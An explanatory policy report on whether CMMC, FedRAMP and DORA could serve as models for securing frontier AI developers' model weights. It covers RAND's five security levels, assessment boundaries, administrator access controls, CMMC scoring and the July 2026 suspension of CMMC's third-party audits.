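# CMMC, FedRAMP and DORA as models for securing frontier AI developers

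## Government security rules for suppliers, and what an AI lab would have to protect

Governments use CMMC, FedRAMP and DORA to regulate how private companies secure their computer systems. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) applies to companies that work for the US Defense Department. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) applies to companies that sell cloud computing to US federal agencies. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the European Union, and extends to their technology suppliers.

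Policy researchers now look to such rules for ways to secure frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The asset to protect is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without going through its developer.

### Why regulate a supplier's security at all

A company that suffers a breach bears only part of the damage. Its customers, and sometimes people who have never heard of it, bear the rest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a security measure costs a supplier $3 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious breach by five percentage points. A breach would cost the supplier $20 million and everyone else $180 million. The measure is worth 5% of $20 million, or $1 million a year, to the supplier, so a supplier acting in its own interest would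 not buy it. Counting everyone's losses, though, the measure is worth $10 million a year, more than three times its price. In general, a firm left to itself spends up to the reduction in risk multiplied by its own loss, while the right amount depends on the total loss. A regulator, or a customer with enough bargaining power, tries to close that gap by penalizing neglect or rewarding good security.

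*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US research organization RAND, compared American security regimes in fields from nuclear power to payment cards. It found this reasoning clearest where a breach could be catastrophic for outsiders. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical facility, and the facility's owner would bear little of the harm they suffered from sabotage. In other industries, one company's weak security could harm the rest. Electric utilities share power in times of stress, so one careless utility can endanger the whole grid, and after years of blackouts the industry wrote common standards. Card companies did much the same after widespread fraud.

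The study's remaining rationale has less to do with market failure. A government that gives sensitive data to a contractor wants the data kept as safe as it would be in the government's own offices, so it makes security a condition of the work. CMMC and FedRAMP both follow this rationale. Because the government is the customer and the data is its own, it can set terms as any large buyer does, and a company that dislikes them can sell to someone else.

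### The three regimes

Before CMMC, the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) let its contractors vouch for their own security. In 2019 auditors examined a sample of them and, as Mitch and colleagues recount, found that they did not consistently apply the required protections. Some lacked even multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The department responded with CMMC, a certification scheme in which outside assessors would check many of the firms. According to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, the scheme covers contractors and subcontractors that hold federal contract information or controlled unclassified information (CUI). Federal contract information is anything a company receives or produces under a government contract that the government does not intend to publish. CUI is more sensitive. It is unclassified,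 but a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to restrict its handling. The first phase began on November 10, 2025, and relies on self-assessment, in which a supplier formally states that it meets the requirements. Contractors remain in that phase because the department suspended the next one in July 2026.

FedRAMP is older, dating from a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on December 8, 2011, when agencies were starting to move their systems onto rented computers. Without a common process, each agency would have had to examine the same cloud service separately. OMB's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (2024) says the purpose is to speed up adoption of cloud services through an authorization that other agencies can reuse. Congress put the program into law in December 2022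 and placed it in the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. According to the wording quoted in FedRAMP's *Timeline*, the law covers cloud products and services that process unclassified information used by agencies. OMB replaced the old policy in July 2024, which the program's own office viewed as amounting to "a new program with the same name" (FedRAMP, 2022).

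DORA addresses a different risk, that a computer failure could stop the financial system from working. It entered into force on January 16, 2023 and has applied since January 17, 2025 to more than 20 types of financial entity, according to *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, a page by ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority. National authorities supervise the financial firms, but many of those firms depend on the same few technology companies, so an outage at one supplier could disrupt hundreds of banks at once. DORA therefore lets the three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, designate a supplier as a critical third-party provider and oversee it directly. This oversight is in addition to each bank's own duty to manage its suppliers, according to the European Banking Authority's *DORA oversight*. Officials meeting in Paris on December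 2, 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to come under direct supervision too, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

### Model weights

Nearly everything expensive about developing a frontier model goes into its weights, which fill terabytes of storage. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since surpassed. Rebuilding such a model takes computing power, data and training methods, but a thief with the weights needs only machines to run it on and the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the thief may be able to work out from the file. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief can also train the model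 further for its own purposes and, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, needs no research of its own to do so.

Nobody can revoke stolen model weights the way a company resets a stolen password or a bank cancels a stolen card. While a model runs on its developer's machines, the developer can refuse dangerous requests, keep records and cut off users. It can do none of this once a copy runs elsewhere. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, made the same point about weights that developers release on purpose, saying that local copies limit anyone's ability to monitor use and misuse. It also noted that large, heavily used models are likelier to run in commercial data centers, which gives legal takedown demands a target. That helps somewhat if the thief is a criminal gang renting servers, but very little if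 the thief is a foreign state with its own data centers.

RAND knew of one frontier model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked irretrievably by 2024, and cited press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. A stolen model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after better models have reduced its commercial value.

A government might care about a file that belongs to a private company and contains none of the government's data, mainly because someone who stole the model could use it to harm the public. In May 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its latest Claude model could help in developing biological weapons. Google strengthened its security after judging that a version of Gemini was close to being able to assist in damaging cyberattacks. Mitch and colleagues, who report both cases, conclude that the public would bear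 most of the harm from a theft, as it would at a chemical plant. They add a version of the weak-link argument, that labs racing one another may each skimp on security if they expect the others to do so. They also give a reason closer to CMMC's, which is that agencies now use commercial models and could be misled by one that someone has tampered with.

One serious argument against state intervention is that AI labs already have a strong reason to protect their weights, which are the most valuable thing they own. Several labs have published security commitments, and many have the money and skill to carry them out. Mitch and colleagues also concede that there is little precedent showing how a lapse at an AI company would cause great harm to society. But a lab's commercial interest extends only to its own commercial losses. A foreign intelligence service might quietly run a stolen model for its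 own purposes without ever taking a customer from the lab, so the theft could matter a great deal to everyone else while doing the lab almost no financial damage. How much state intervention this justifies depends on how dangerous one thinks the models are or will become, and the evidence of danger is thinner for AI models than for reactors or power grids.

CMMC and FedRAMP protect the government's information, and DORA helps keep financial services running. A regime for model weights would instead protect the supplier's own asset.

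A defense contractor can often keep the government's files in one part of its network and run the rest of its business as it likes. An AI lab uses its weights in training, research, internal tools and the product it sells, so rules for protecting them affect most of its work. Protecting the weights can also conflict with keeping a service available. DORA's supervisors want a service to stay up, but a thief can copy a model without interrupting the service, and RAND's strictest protections put security well ahead of availability.

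### RAND's five security levels

How secure a system is depends on who is attacking it, so RAND defined five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker that a system at each level can probably stop. The sizes and budgets below, as reproduced by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, roughly describe the most capable operation in each class.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Rough upper limit of one operation |
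|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with less money and skill but significant access |
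| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state infrastructure |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades |

The attacker's budget rises a millionfold from SL1 to SL5. SL3 covers disgruntled employees, whom SL2 leaves out, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. The difference between SL4 and SL5 depends as much on a state's priorities as on its skill. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 SL4 operations a year, but only a handful of SL5 operations.

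RAND also used published cases and interviews with security and AI experts to draw up a benchmark for each level, which lists the minimum measures a system would need. The SL3 list includes the measures of CMMC's highest level, and the SL4 list includes FedRAMP's strictest standard. These are only a few of the dozens of items on each list, so a company that met CMMC's top level would not necessarily have reached SL3.

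The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, which it defined cautiously as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop attacks by those states. Other researchers have since written a first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

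The levels also cover only model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a separate scale for a lab's research ideas, which can leak in a conversation over dinner.

### The four parts of a compliance regime

RAND offered its benchmarks as guidance for security teams and stressed that they were not a compliance regime. A list of measures becomes a regime when somebody has the power to impose it, checks whether companies follow it and acts when they don't. Mitch and colleagues divide the regimes they studied, and the ones they sketch for AI labs, into four parts: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, compliance verification, and enforcement. They found that where one part was weak, fewer companies complied and more gaps remained. They could not establish which design produces the best security, because there is too little public data on how well the regulated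 companies withstand attack.

For a supplier, the requirements come first. They may prescribe a specific security measure, called a control, such as a second form of identification at login, or they may specify a result and let the company choose the method.

The next step is verification, by self-assessment, outside audit or automated monitoring. The choice of method matters a good deal. For years the US health department relied mostly on hospitals and insurers to assess their own protection of patient records. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found widespread noncompliance.

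Companies that fail to comply face fines, public disclosure or the loss of a contract or license. Regulators use these penalties sparingly and usually give companies time to fix problems. The threat of losing a contract also deters only companies that want the contract.

All this depends on the legal authority, staff and expertise that Mitch and colleagues put first on their list, though a supplier may notice them only when they are missing. The American grid's standards were voluntary for years, and some utilities did not fully follow them until Congress authorized penalties in 2005. The agency responsible for the chemical plants' rules could no longer enforce them after their statute expired in 2023. FedRAMP's statute is also due to expire, in December 2027.

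## The security requirements in CMMC, FedRAMP and DORA

CMMC and FedRAMP take most of their requirements from general-use catalogs published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's technical standards agency. DORA's requirements come directly from EU law, and most of them apply to a technology supplier only when a financial firm writes them into a contract.

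### The three levels of CMMC

The Defense Department wrote very little of CMMC's content itself. According to the department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Model Overview*, the scheme combines a clause from the general federal purchasing rules with one complete NIST publication and part of another. The officials in charge of a purchase choose the required CMMC level based on the kind of information the contractor will handle. Contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products are exempt, according to the regulation, eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024).

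CMMC Level 1 protects federal contract information and has 15 requirements. A contractor must let only authorized users into its systems, escort visitors, wipe or destroy storage media before discarding them, run antivirus software and fix flaws promptly, but it does not have to use multifactor authentication. A competent IT department would meet most of these requirements anyway.

Level 2 protects CUI and consists of the 110 requirements in NIST Special Publication 800-171, Revision 2. A contractor must use multifactor authentication, encrypt CUI when sending it, keep logs that can trace an action to a person, and maintain a written plan describing how it meets each requirement. NIST started from its moderate set of controls for federal systems and removed those that concerned only government agencies, that companies would normally meet without being told, or that had little to do with confidentiality.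 As a result, Level 2 does little to protect against outages. For instance, a contractor must keep backups of CUI confidential but doesn't need a standby site.

Level 3 adds 24 requirements from a supplement, Special Publication 800-172, which NIST wrote to counter well-resourced, persistent attackers. The contractor needs a security operations center that operates around the clock, a response team it can deploy within 24 hours, and a penetration test (a simulated attack) at least once a year. It must also search its network for intruders that its alarms have missed. The department chose these 24 from a list of 35 and left out dual authorization, which requires two people to approve a critical operation.

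While CMMC remains in its first phase, the Department of War may require only Levels 1 and 2.

### FedRAMP's baselines

FedRAMP uses a much larger NIST catalog, Special Publication 800-53, which covers the government's own systems. A cloud service has to meet only the controls required for the level of harm its failure could cause.

Federal agencies rate that harm separately for confidentiality, integrity (nobody has altered the information) and availability. Limited harm counts as low, serious harm as moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm as high. The system as a whole then takes the highest of the three ratings:

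level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

If a leak from a service that stores benefit claims would do serious harm, but a day's outage would do only limited harm, the service is rated moderate overall. Its provider then has to meet the moderate controls for availability too. FedRAMP's moderate baseline has 23 controls on contingency planning alone, including alternate storage and processing sites.

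In June 2026 FedRAMP replaced its Low, Moderate and High levels with lettered classes, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) matches to the old names. The older control counts below come from FedRAMP's *Rev. 5 Transition Overview* (2023), and the current ones come from the control lists in the new rules (FedRAMP, 2026). Both sets of counts include enhancements, which are numbered additions that make a basic control stricter.

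| Class | Former level | Controls in 2023 | Controls in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | No full baseline; a recent outside audit plus selected FedRAMP rules |
| B | Low | 156 | 155 |
| C | Moderate | 323 | 322 |
| D | High | 410 | 409 |

Each list no longer includes the plan of action and milestones, a control in which a provider records its known weaknesses and its deadlines for fixing them. FedRAMP now has separate rules on finding and reporting vulnerabilities. Class A is a temporary step for providers that intend to move to a higher class. Providers can qualify for Class A with a SOC 2 Type II report, a common commercial security audit, from the past 12 months.

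The provider chooses which class to pursue, but each agency decides how sensitive its own use of the service is, and the two often differ. FedRAMP encourages agencies to reuse its assessment materials for systems rated above or below the level of the original assessment. It says the levels show how thorough the assessment materials are, not how secure the service is. According to the assessment firm Schellman, FedRAMP has said that a Class B system can be more secure than a Class D one.

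These lists belong to the older of FedRAMP's two routes, called Rev5 after the fifth revision of the NIST catalog. Under the newer route, FedRAMP 20x, providers show that they achieve a set of security outcomes called the Key Security Indicators. As of July, FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot 20x for Class D in late 2026 and open it formally in early 2027.

### DORA's duties and Article 30

DORA requires a financial firm to maintain a written framework for managing technology risk, rather than to meet a numbered baseline like those in CMMC and FedRAMP. The firm's board is ultimately responsible for the framework. The firm must identify the systems and suppliers it depends on, protect them, detect problems, and plan how to recover. Most firms must review the framework at least once a year.

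Under DORA, a financial firm classifies each incident by measures such as how many clients it affected, how long it lasted and how much data the firm lost. If the incident is major, the firm must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying it, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. The firm then sends a fuller report within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final one a month after that. It must also test the systems behind its critical or important functions every year, and supervisors select some firms for more demanding tests that imitate real attackers.

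DORA's Article 30 turns part of this into contract terms for suppliers. Every contract for technology services must describe the service, name the countries where the supplier will process and store data, and include terms on protecting the data. The supplier has to return the data in an accessible form if it goes bankrupt or the contract ends. It must also help during an incident, either free of charge or at a price set beforehand, and cooperate with the financial firm's regulators.

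A longer list applies when the service supports a critical or important function, meaning one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, its services or its ability to meet the conditions of its license. The supplier must then accept measurable performance targets, test its own contingency plans and give the customer and its regulators broad rights to inspect and audit. The contract must also give the customer time to move to another provider. The article's only requirement for the security measures themselves is that they provide an appropriate level of security for the customer, and the parties have to work out what "appropriate" means.

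### Administrator access under each regime

Administrators can read, change and copy nearly everything on the systems they run, and can often erase the records of what they did, so their accounts are valuable to attackers. All three regimes restrict these accounts, but they differ in how much they leave to the supplier's judgment.

CMMC is the most prescriptive of the three. At Level 2, a contractor must apply least privilege, giving each person only the access their job requires. Administrators must use an ordinary account for non-administrative work. The contractor must block everyone else from administrative functions and log each use of those functions. It must also require multifactor authentication for administrator accounts, even when the administrator logs in at the machine itself. These requirements are the same for a workshop with one administrator and a manufacturer with hundreds.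 The contractor still chooses its own products and decides how many administrators it needs.

FedRAMP's Rev5 lists are risk-based, requiring more controls where a failure could cause more harm. Class B requires multifactor authentication for administrators but has no least-privilege control. Class C adds that control and six enhancements, one of which requires the provider to review users' privileges periodically. Class D adds two more enhancements and special monitoring of privileged users.

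Under 20x, the provider has to achieve an outcome instead. FedRAMP's *Identity and Access Management* (2026) calls for persistently reviewed measures to ensure that "each user or device can only access the resources they need." A provider could meet this requirement by closely monitoring permanent administrator accounts or by granting administrative access for an hour at a time. An assessor then has to judge whether the chosen method works.

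DORA combines a broad outcome with more specific rules. Article 9 requires the financial firm to limit access to what legitimate and approved activities require. The European Commission's more detailed rules, in Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, require the firm to grant administrator access only as needed and to use strong authentication for it. The firm must also review access rights at least every six months on systems that support critical or important functions, and at least yearly on the rest. None of these rules directly binds an outside supplier's administrators, so a bank that wants its cloud provider to follow the same timetable has to negotiate for it.

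### What RAND found about rigid and flexible rules

Mitch and colleagues found that regimes protecting government data tended to be more prescriptive than the others. Fixed rules are easy to understand, and they are easy to enforce because a missing measure is hard to dispute. A security manager who worked under the rules for classified contracts told them that the lack of ambiguity made compliance easier. Other interviewees found such rules too rigid for the variety of real workplaces. One security expert described companies that complete the required steps and assume they are secure, without forming their own strategy.

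The researchers illustrate the case for flexibility with a university building that stores dangerous chemicals. A rule requiring a fence would make the university enclose a large part of an open campus, even though controlling entry to the one building would protect the chemicals better. A company that can choose its own method can also pick the cheapest one that works and change it as attacks change.

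But a company under flexible rules may do too little, so someone has to review its plan. Reviewers disagree about what is sufficient, and reviewing thousands of individual plans takes a large expert staff. Flexible rules are also harder for suppliers to follow. Small medical practices, for example, had trouble completing the risk assessments that health privacy law required because they lacked the expertise. The Defense Department averaged about 212,000 prime contractors a year between 2018 and 2021 and could hardly approve a custom plan for each. Reviewing custom plans would be easier for a regulator that supervised only a few large AI developers.

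Many regimes combine the two styles. Federal rules for chemical plants applied only to sites that held enough of a dangerous substance, and those sites then had to meet 18 performance standards using methods they chose themselves. The payment card industry sets detailed requirements but accepts an alternative if a company can show that it achieves the same objective.

Mitch and colleagues based these findings on case studies and interviews, and they spoke with relatively few current employees of AI labs.

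### Where the assessment stops

Each requirement applies only inside the assessment boundary, which is the set of systems, people and places that an assessment covers. Changing the boundary can affect a supplier's workload more than moving up or down a level.

CMMC's assessment boundary depends on where the government's information is handled. For CUI, the boundary includes the systems that process, store or transmit the information, the systems that protect those, and anything the contractor has not isolated from them, physically or by technical means. A firm that lets CUI circulate on its ordinary office network can therefore bring the whole company into the assessment.

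If a manufacturer has 1,000 computers and only 60 handle military drawings, it can move those 60 onto a separate network, often called an enclave. It then no longer has to secure and document the other 940 to the same standard. This saves less work if the whole company shares one login system, because that system protects the enclave and so remains within the scope of the assessment.

Shrinking the boundary can improve security because when fewer people and machines have access to the drawings, an attacker has fewer ways to reach them. But nobody checks the remaining 940 computers, and if the isolation is weaker than the manufacturer believes, an intruder can break into one of them and reach the drawings from there.

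FedRAMP tries to keep the assessment boundary narrow. Its *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The stated aim is to avoid reviewing components that don't affect the security of the service. Software that agencies install on their own machines, such as a mobile app, is generally outside the boundary. If the service relies on an outside company in a way that could affect federal data, the provider must explain why it uses that company and how it limits the risk.

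The provider draws this boundary itself, and assessors and agencies then have to follow its reasoning. FedRAMP kept finding problems with diagrams of boundaries and data flows, so in 2023 it added very specific instructions for them. The test for what falls inside the boundary depends on federal data, so it would cover an AI lab's model weights only to the extent that they affect such data.

DORA's requirements depend instead on which of the financial firm's functions a service supports. The firm must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services and mark which of them support a critical or important function. A supplier can't avoid the requirements by moving a bank's data to a separate network, because an outage could still stop the bank's payments. But it has a reason to argue that its service supports nothing critical, since the more demanding part of Article 30 would then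 not apply. The bank may be glad to agree because it would have less to test and monitor, though its supervisor can object.

### How the requirements age

Defense contractors still follow Revision 2 of NIST Special Publication 800-171, which dates from February 2020, although NIST published Revision 3 in May 2024. The Defense Department's contract clause required whichever revision was current when the department invited bids, so Revision 3 would have applied to new contracts almost at once. Days before NIST released it, the department changed the clause to keep Revision 2. The CMMC regulation followed that October and cited Revision 2 by its date, so the department must amend the regulation to adopt a later one. When the department suspended the next phase of CMMC in July 2026, it confirmed that it would continue to enforce Revision 2.

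The reason was that contractors had spent years working toward one list and assessors had trained on it, so changing it just as certification was about to start would have made some of that work useless. But contractors miss NIST's improvements as a result. Revision 3 has only 97 requirements, mainly because NIST merged many of the old ones, but it adds groups on planning, buying systems and services, and supply-chain risks. FedRAMP added supply-chain controls to its baselines in 2023.

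FedRAMP had been slow too. NIST issued the fifth revision of its larger catalog in September 2020, and FedRAMP began moving providers to it only in May 2023. Many controls in the catalog leave a value unspecified, such as how often a provider must repeat a check, and FedRAMP used to set most of these values itself. According to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026), it generally based them on older standards, which the defense and homeland security departments had agreed on before any adoption of commercial cloud services.

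FedRAMP also concluded that providers were treating its minimums as maximums. If the value was 30 days, almost all providers aimed for 30 days, even when their commercial service might perform the same check daily. In June 2026 FedRAMP therefore dropped the vast majority of its values, and providers now state what they actually do. FedRAMP expects this to improve security and make documentation more accurate, but the change becomes compulsory only from January 2027, so its effect is still unknown. A provider that used to meet the 30-day minimum reluctantly could now write 60 days, and an agency would have to notice and object.

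Flexible wording alone doesn't keep security requirements up to date. The standards for chemical plants set outcomes, but the Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without reviewing or updating the accompanying cybersecurity guidance, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them. DORA's detailed rules avoid part of this problem by requiring strong authentication in line with "leading practices" without naming a particular technology. The Commission can also amend those rules without changing DORA itself, which it must review by January 2028.

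## How CMMC checks defense contractors, and why its audits were suspended

Defense contractors already had to meet the 110 requirements of CMMC Level 2 before CMMC existed, and the program gave the Pentagon a way to check whether they did. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended assessments by outsiders, the most demanding part of the check, four months before they were due to become a common condition of winning contracts.

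### Who assesses whom

At Level 1, a contractor checks itself against the 15 basic requirements every year and enters the result in a department database, the Supplier Performance Risk System. A senior company official then affirms that the contractor complies.

At Level 2, who does the assessment depends on the kind of CUI involved. According to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, contractors may assess themselves only if the information is not defense related. The others must hire a third-party assessor, which is an accredited private firm. A Level 2 assessment is valid for three years, but the company must repeat its affirmation every year or its status lapses.

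Companies assessing themselves and outside assessors apply the same test. A NIST guide divides the 110 requirements into 320 smaller objectives, and a company meets a requirement only if it satisfies every objective under it. According to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026), an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the outside team reads policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests selected security measures. A company assessing itself is supposed to be just as thorough, but a manager who is sure the company kept last month's access logs may never check, whereas an outsider who asks for them will find out whether they exist.

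Level 3 is for the most critical CUI. A contractor first needs a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor, and then the department's own Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center checks the 24 additional requirements.

| Assessment | Who carries it out | How often | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | The contractor | Every year | Still required |
| Level 2 (Self) | The contractor | Every three years | Still required |
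| Level 2 (C3PAO) | An accredited private firm | Every three years | Available, but the department may not require it |
| Level 3 | The department's assessment center | Every three years | The department may not require it |

A private body called the Cyber AB authorizes the assessment firms and hears contractors' appeals of their results. It works under a contract that costs the department nothing. Each assessment firm must pass a Level 2 assessment by the government center, because it will see its clients' weaknesses. GAO reports that the person leading an assessment needs at least five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit.

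### How the scoring works

The CMMC regulation scores Level 2 by subtraction. Every contractor starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each requirement it fails to meet:

score = 110 − 5a − 3b − c

Here a, b and c are the numbers of unmet requirements worth five, three and one points, respectively. A contractor that keeps no usable logs loses five points. It loses three for giving employees more access than their jobs require, and one for letting administrators do everyday work from their administrator accounts. There are 44 five-point requirements, 14 three-point ones and 51 one-point ones, so a contractor that met none of them would score 110 − 220 − 42 − 51 = −203. The remaining requirement is the written security plan, which has no point value because nobody can complete an assessment without one.

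Only two requirements allow partial credit. A contractor loses five points if it has no multifactor authentication, but three if only remote users and administrators have it. It loses five points for not encrypting CUI, but three for encrypting it with a product that the government has not validated.

A contractor that scores below 110 can still obtain a conditional status, which lets it win contracts while it fixes the remaining gaps. It needs at least 88 points, or 80% of the total. It may postpone only one-point requirements, with an exception for encryption that works but lacks government validation. It must already meet some one-point requirements, including escorting visitors and keeping CUI off public websites.

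Suppose a firm fails one five-point requirement, two three-point requirements and four one-point requirements. Its score is 110 − 5 − 6 − 4 = 95, above the 88 needed for conditional status. But if the five-point gap is missing logs, and the three-point gaps are excessive access rights and a failure to scan for malware, the firm still can't get that status, because it may not postpone fixing any of those three. Once it fixes them, its score rises to 106, and it can qualify with the four one-point gaps still open, provided none of them is on the excluded list.

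Another firm might fail 22 one-point requirements, none of them excluded. It would score exactly 88 and qualify at once, although the firm with 95 did not. A contracting officer therefore can't tell from the score alone whether a company is eligible, and for many companies the limits on what they may postpone matter more than the threshold.

The firm then has 180 days to close its gaps and confirm the repairs through another assessment. If it misses the deadline, its conditional status expires, and it can't win further contracts requiring Level 2 until it earns a new status. Under Department of War guidance, the three years run from the date of the conditional status, so a slow repair doesn't extend them.

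Level 1 has no such grace period, so a contractor must meet all 15 requirements. At Level 3, each of the 24 extra requirements is worth one point, and a contractor needs 20 points for conditional status. It can't postpone the most important requirements, such as running a round-the-clock security operations center.

### From trust to certification

DFARS 252.204-7012, a contract clause in the department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules, requires companies that hold CUI to follow NIST's requirements and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Contractors have had to follow the NIST requirements since 2017, according to CSIS, and for eight years they largely reported on their own compliance. The department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation. Ten companies are too few to estimate how common violations were, but the result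 gave little reason to trust that other contractors were complying.

By then Congress had used the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 to tell the department to build a consistent framework. The original CMMC had five levels and required outside certification at every one. Contractors said it was complicated and expensive, and objected most to paying for the assessments. Small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the department's suppliers, so this was a serious political and practical problem. In November 2021 the department announced a simpler version with three levels and more self-assessment.

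Turning that announcement into binding rules took nearly four years. The department finalized the regulation that defines the program in October 2024, and the purchasing rule that puts it into contracts in September 2025. The purchasing rule started a rollout in four yearly phases:

- Phase I, from November 2025, relied on self-assessment.
- Phase II, due in November 2026, would have brought in third-party assessment for many contractors with CUI.
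- Phase III, due in November 2027, would have added the government's Level 3 assessments.
- Phase IV, due in November 2028, would have applied CMMC to every covered contract.

Even before the suspension, the department applied the program unevenly. The 2024 regulation envisaged a CMMC clause in every contract involving CUI from Phase I onward, but the 2025 purchasing rule let individual program offices decide during the first three years, according to *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026). Ramish and Prince, both lawyers, read this as a sign that the department may have doubted its suppliers' ability or willingness to comply. Some offices, however, demanded outside certificates early. By March 2026, the Navy, the Air Force and the Army Corps of Engineers were including CMMC requirements in requests for bids, some asking for self-assessment and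 others for certification, according to *CMMC News 2026* (Secureframe, 2026), a chronology by a compliance software company.

### Too few assessors, or too few contractors ready for them

By December 2025 the Cyber AB had authorized 92 assessment firms. Another 14 had passed their own government assessment and were awaiting authorization, and 14 more were in line to be assessed. The country had 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 could lead an assessment.

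The Pentagon later set these numbers against more than 100,000 companies that it said would need an outside assessment. If each needed one every three years, assessors would have to complete about 33,000 a year. Every qualified lead would then have to run about 115 a year, or more than two a week. That is plainly impossible for a job that involves reading a company's records, interviewing its staff and testing its systems. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, had reported in May that experts wanted thousands of assessors in place of the hundred or so available, to shorten waits and bring down fees. (The figure of about 100, which Pentagon officials also used, matches the number of assessment firms. The number of individual assessors was several times higher.)

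However, the 100,000 companies would not all have needed certificates on November 10, 2026. The Cyber AB said at a public meeting in June that the requirement could start appearing in new bids on that date, and that existing contracts would not change midway. The total is also open to question. CSIS says the department expected most small businesses to need only Level 1, because they largely don't handle CUI. Some of the demand for assessors arose because large contractors required Level 2 from many small companies anyway, unsure whether they might later share CUI with them.

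Contractors also appear to have been slow to prepare, and more assessors would not have helped those that had yet to install their security measures. According to Secureframe, the Cyber AB counted 1,074 Level 2 certificates and 103 authorized assessment firms at the end of March 2026, or about ten certificates per firm in the 17 months after the department finalized the program. Some of those firms were newly authorized, and the count leaves out assessments that were unfinished or that contractors failed, so it doesn't prove that assessors were idle. But Ramish and Prince heard from small and nontraditional suppliers that many remained far from full compliance, and DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* reported that years of delay and misunderstanding had led some vendors to put off the work.

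Both explanations are probably right, but at different times. Few contractors were ready in early 2026, and a firm deadline would have sent far more of them to assessors at once.

GAO found in March 2026 that the department had never assessed the risk of having too few assessors or written down how it would respond. Officials replied that such factors were outside their control, and that they could waive the assessment requirement if it caused serious trouble. GAO answered that waivers would leave the shortage in place and, if used often, could defeat the program's purpose. The department's own policy also ruled out waivers for work that only contractors cleared to handle classified information may perform. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for these risks, and four months later it suspended the assessments.

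A regulator of frontier AI developers would need far fewer assessors, though it might still struggle to find qualified ones.

### The suspension of July 2026

Two memoranda halted the rollout on July 13, 2026. In memorandum 26-P-1023, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, stopped the move to Phase II and ordered a 60-day review of the whole program, according to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog. In the other, Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, told purchasing staff to remove third-party and Level 3 assessments from open bids as soon as practicable. For existing contracts, they could wait until the next routine modification or until just before the government next exercised an option to extend. They could not grant waivers during the review because there was nothing left to waive. On September 3, the department's head of contracting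 policy turned these instructions into a formal departure from the purchasing rules, MeriTalk reported.

Davies's memorandum called CMMC "structurally incompatible" with the department's need to expand its supplier base quickly. The public announcement, the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), said the program's "prohibitive compliance costs" were driving innovative companies out of defense work. Davies told reporters that there were too few assessors and that going ahead could cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year.

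The shortage of assessors is a good argument for delaying a requirement to hire them. Cost is a weaker argument, because the suspension removes only part of it. Secureframe reports Small Business Administration estimates that a company that assesses itself still spends about two-thirds of what certification would cost. Most of that money goes into security measures that contractors with CUI have been required to have since 2017. During the review, Davies and Duffey visited Kform, a small manufacturer in Virginia. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* quotes its chief executive describing a choice each year between buying a robot, hiring an engineer and complying with CMMC. He was talking about the burden of compliance as a whole, and his company still has to meet all 110 requirements if it holds CUI.

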